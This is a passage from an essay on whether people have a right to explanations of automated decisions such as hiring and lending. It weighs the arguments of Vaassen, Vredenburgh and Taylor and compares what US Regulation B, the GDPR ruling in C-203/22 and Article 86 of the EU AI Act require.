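2. People are interested in causal explanations largely because these help them to predict and influence what happens.
3. So an opaque system hides ways of influencing its decisions.
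4. If the decisions are life-changing, this stops people from shaping their lives according to their own goals, which undermines their autonomy.
5. Autonomy matters morally, so transparency about such decisions is worth demanding.

Vaassen tests the argument on an imaginary program, GOV-1, that selects people for all government jobs using a questionnaire. No team of humans or other program would choose better candidates. Rejected applicants can have their cases reconsidered without AI, the government answers for any mistakes, and the public trusts the system. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers. A student who hopes to work for the government can't tell whether she should go on an international exchange or concentrate on her grades, or whether she was wrong to leave the student union for an extra maths course. She has a reasonable complaint even though the system is reliable, fair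 and accountable.

She needs to know the patterns that hold for most applicants, not what makes someone a good civil servant or how GOV-1 works inside. Vaassen compares this to a volume switch, which people can understand without knowing about the wiring. She should know if GOV-1 almost never selects people without a degree. But she could safely ignore a pattern in which having no numerals in a Twitter handle raised an applicant's chances by 0.02 per cent, and only for white women with foreign law degrees. A causal explanation can also be true but useless to her, such as a list of the numbered nodes in the network that her application had activated.

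A list of key predictors alone would not be enough for her. If the government announced that GOV-1 relies mainly on grades and exchanges, she would know which factors to consider, but not whether an exchange is worth a lower grade, or even whether it counts in her favour. On Vaassen's account, grasping a causal explanation includes understanding how the outcome changes with its causes. The government could meet this requirement by adding the direction and rough size of each effect, and any important combinations of factors.

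Timing matters too, because the student may have spent four years on the wrong course by the time a rejection letter arrives. Vaassen points out that we can give causal explanations of things that haven't happened yet, such as the rejection someone would receive if she applied. His argument therefore supports publishing the general pattern in advance at least as strongly as it supports sending individual explanations afterwards. Even bad news can help people plan, since someone who learns that an insurer will always refuse her because of an existing illness can look for another insurer.

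The close connection Vaassen draws between opacity and lack of control follows partly from his definition of opacity as being unable to grasp causal explanations. Someone who found a system opaque because nobody would justify its rules could reject this definition. But his argument about GOV-1 doesn't depend on it, because the student's problem is that she doesn't know how to influence the decision, whether or not that counts as opacity. The argument supports a duty to reveal causes of the output when a decision is important and people can prepare for it, but not a duty to reveal what causes what in the domain.

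Vaassen also admits that transparency has drawbacks. If people learn that GOV-1 favors members of debating clubs, students may join only to improve their chances. The clubs might then get worse at teaching people to argue, and membership would become a less reliable sign of ability. If attending an expensive private university improves people's chances, publishing this may mainly help the rich.

### Informed self-advocacy

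Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whose hero is arrested and eventually executed without ever learning what he has done. She compares him to schoolteachers in Washington, D.C., who lost their jobs partly because of a secret and complicated model, and could find nobody to explain why. Both lacked what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, a group of three abilities:

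- Representation is the ability to tell decision-makers about one's interests and values, for instance by commenting on a proposed rule.
- Agency is the ability to adapt one's behaviour to the rules in order to get what one wants.
- Accountability is the ability to get mistakes and unfair decisions put right.

Vredenburgh thinks a claim to explanation is a right only if it protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, does so better than the alternatives, and doesn't place an intolerable burden on anyone concerned. She argues that claims to explanation meet these conditions in hierarchical institutions that people can't reasonably avoid. These include private companies that distribute something people need for a decent life, such as credit in many societies.

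To contest a decision, a person might need only evidence that something is wrong, not an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him after a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. That was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most people don't have a father who is a lawyer. If an employer tells a woman that it rejected her because of her credit score, she probably won't know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is doubtful whether the score is a good sign of it. So a true list of key predictors would not enable her to contest the decision.

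Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to two kinds of explanation. For representation and accountability, they need to know the rule and the main reasons in its favour. For agency, they need to know the rule and some causal generalisations that will help them satisfy it. She specifies that these should concern the causes of social outcomes, such as whether people repay loans, and not the history of a particular decision. Unlike Vaassen, she therefore asks for causal knowledge of the domain.

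The lending example casts doubt on this part of her proposal. Our lender would have to publish its scoring rule together with the finding that income affects repayment but savings don't. An applicant who relied on the finding might ignore her savings, although she could have learned from the rule alone that another 5,000 in savings would get her the loan.

Vredenburgh's proposal works better if the rule rewards the causes of repayment, because then what applicants do to satisfy the rule will also make them better borrowers. She hopes that publishing causes will discourage people from pursuing mere signs of the desired outcome, as the students do when they join debating clubs. But applicants respond to what the lender rewards, so if it keeps rewarding savings, they will keep borrowing from their relatives, whatever it publishes about repayment.

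The finding about repayment is more useful for challenging the rule. Anyone who knows both can ask the lender why it gives so much weight to savings when they have no effect on repayment. The lender will have to answer, and it may have a good reason, such as that savings still help to predict repayment.

People can sometimes successfully challenge a decision knowing only the rule behind it. The Australian government used an algorithm to look for people who had received too much in benefits. The algorithm spread each person's annual income evenly across the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned 26,000 in six months, then had no work for six months and claimed benefits. The algorithm would count her as earning 1,000 every fortnight, even when she earned nothing, and the government might demand money she didn't owe. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could see what had gone wrong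 and correct it without an individual explanation of why the algorithm had picked them out.

To keep costs down, Vredenburgh would let institutions describe their rules in general terms, even if the description is only approximately true of a complicated model. She would also give people free access to experts, like the caseworkers who help claimants deal with a welfare office. She points out that several legal systems already require institutions to state their rules and give reasons, which suggests that institutions can afford to. This is good evidence about the cost of stating rules and giving reasons, but not about the cost of finding out what makes people repay, which Vredenburgh acknowledges takes social science.

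Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Vredenburgh, too, limits the right. She thinks it doesn't apply when little is at stake, and that institutions may give more abstract explanations when they distribute benefits than when they impose harms.

### Asking for reasons

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that people have good motives for wanting explanations, but thinks automated systems may be unable to provide what would satisfy those motives. She leaves open whether explanations must be causal. She assumes only that we can at least partly explain a decision by identifying something that made a difference to it, and that a good explanation suits the context in which someone asks for it.

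In Taylor's main example, a lender refuses someone a mortgage because he has no long-term record of borrowing. Knowing this may be enough if he wants to do better next time. But if he wants to know whether the refusal was fair, he will ask why a record of borrowing makes a difference. Perhaps it shows that people use credit responsibly, or perhaps it is merely correlated with being well off. The second basis seems less fair, and relying on it could entrench existing inequalities. Taylor concludes that people sometimes need the reason behind a decision, and that neither a list of key predictors nor a counterfactual will give it to them.

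She sees three obstacles to a right to such explanations:

- Some systems are so complicated that we may not be able to find out what made a difference to their decisions.
- It may not make sense to ask an automated system for its reasons. Taylor compares this to blaming a tree for dropping a branch on a car.
- A right to explanation would require companies to reveal far more about their decisions than anyone ever asked of bank managers, which makes the right harder to justify.

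The first obstacle is less serious for loans than it sounds, because the lender can change one entry and rerun even a very complicated model. It matters more when a system has thousands of inputs that mean little on their own.

Whether the second obstacle arises depends on whom we ask. The lender's managers can say why they think using a record of borrowing is acceptable, and a researcher can investigate whether that record mainly reflects wealth. Taylor allows that a system might have its company's reasons "by proxy", but objects that companies often keep those reasons secret. A law could require companies to disclose them, although that wouldn't be cheap.

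Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich or worsens racial injustice, we can object to it without knowing why it does so. This is sensible, and it may be the best way to detect unfairness that no single applicant could notice. But it can't replace explanations for someone who is trying to plan. GOV-1's outcomes are excellent, but the student still doesn't know what to study. Statistics about a lender's approvals also won't show that a clerk mistyped one woman's income. Taylor herself says it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect autonomy.

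Respect seems to require reasons more than the other aims of explanation do. Taylor observes that we ask for reason explanations when we want to hold one another accountable. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, object that the usual explanation programs can't help with this, because they produce an account after the decision that may not match what led to it. Someone who receives such an account doesn't know whether she is right to resent the decision. Babic and Cohen prefer models simple enough to understand directly, even if they are somewhat less accurate.

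Our lender's model is already that simple, so the lender can truthfully tell the applicant how the model calculated her score. She could also ask why savings should count so heavily, and a lender that takes her seriously will have someone reply who can defend or change the policy.

### What US law requires

In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses someone credit to give her the specific principal reasons, or to tell her that she has a right to them. It isn't enough to write that she failed to reach the qualifying score. When the Federal Reserve (1999) proposed changes to the regulation, it said that these notices help some people to identify and remedy credit problems, and that they may help to detect unlawful discrimination.

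The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes an official commentary that settles many of the details. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence".
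- The lender must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness.
- No particular number of reasons is required, but more than four are unlikely to help.

This is a very thin key-predictor explanation. An applicant who reads "age of automobile" may not know whether her car is too old or too new. She can check whether the lender has the right car on file, but she can't plan much. She also won't learn why the lender cares about cars, which she needs to know to judge whether its policy is fair.

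However, the rule excludes some lists of reasons. If the lender scores only income, it can't report savings as a reason, even if it uses an attribution method, such as conditioning, that attributes part of the score to savings. In this respect, Regulation B requires the reasons to be causes of the output, not just correlates of it.

The commentary allows lenders to choose the principal reasons by comparing an applicant on each factor with the average applicant, or with the average among applicants who only just passed. The two comparisons can give different results. Our applicant gets 75,000 points for her income and 125,000 for her savings. In this example, applicants who only just pass have an average income of 100,000 and average savings of 25,000.

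| Comparison group | Average points for income | Average points for savings | Her shortfall on income | Her shortfall on savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 85,000 | 140,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Applicants who only just pass | 100,000 | 125,000 | 25,000 | 0 |

Her main problem is her savings under the first comparison, which gives the same figures as Shapley values with independent drawing, but her only problem is her income under the second. The lender may use either method, so two honest lenders with the same formula could send her different reasons.

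Under the commentary, the reasons a lender gives must also reflect how it reached its decision. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but an official refuses her after reading her file, the reasons must come from the official's review, even if both stages used the same facts. If the lender automatically refuses people for something like a past bankruptcy, it must name that factor. The lender therefore has to explain its decision, which may differ from the model's output.

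The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025, one from 2022 on notices for credit decisions based on complex algorithms and a later one on the proper use of sample forms. They were among 67 documents covered by the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), which did not dispute their conclusions. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

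The withdrawal did not change the regulation or its commentary, and neither of the commentary's requirements about actual reasons has an exception for complicated models. Under an appendix to the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a lender that relied on a factor not printed on the sample form should still add the factor or tick "other" and explain.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), in effect since 21 July, changed other parts of the regulation, covering disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule eliminates the "effects test", under which a lending policy could count as discriminatory because of its effects on a group, whatever the lender intended. Taylor's proposal to judge systems by their outcomes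 therefore has less support in this regulation than it had when she made it.

### What EU law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to have a particular decision explained. Vaassen (2022) thought the regulation gave people only a vague right to be informed.

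The Court of Justice of the European Union took a more generous view on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she might not understand it. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides.

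Our lender could probably meet this standard by sending the applicant its short formula and cut-off, and telling her that she would have passed with savings of 30,000. A bare list of factors seems insufficient, since it doesn't show the procedure or how different data would have changed the result. The words "actually applied" also count against the after-the-fact accounts that worry Babic and Cohen. But the ruling does not require the lender to find out whether savings affect repayment.

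Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Article 86 partly answers Vaassen's complaint that the draft Act required transparency only towards the organisations that use AI systems.

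It is less clear when people can start to use the right. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems of this kind were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments had postponed them to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the same category of high-risk systems, so an applicant can't safely count on it before the later date.

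| | Causes of the output | Key predictors | Counterfactuals | Causal knowledge of the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Only by naming factors that the lender really used | Required | Not required | Not required |
| C-203/22 | Required, as the procedure and principles applied | Probably not enough alone | One acceptable method | Not required |
| Article 86 | Required in part, as the system's role in the decision | May cover the "main elements" | Not mentioned | Not required |

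Vredenburgh's proposal would fill the last column. But this information may not belong in each applicant's letter, because what makes people repay is roughly the same for all of a lender's applicants. A regulator or a public research body could investigate it once and publish the results. The letter could then explain only what the lender did with the applicant's form.
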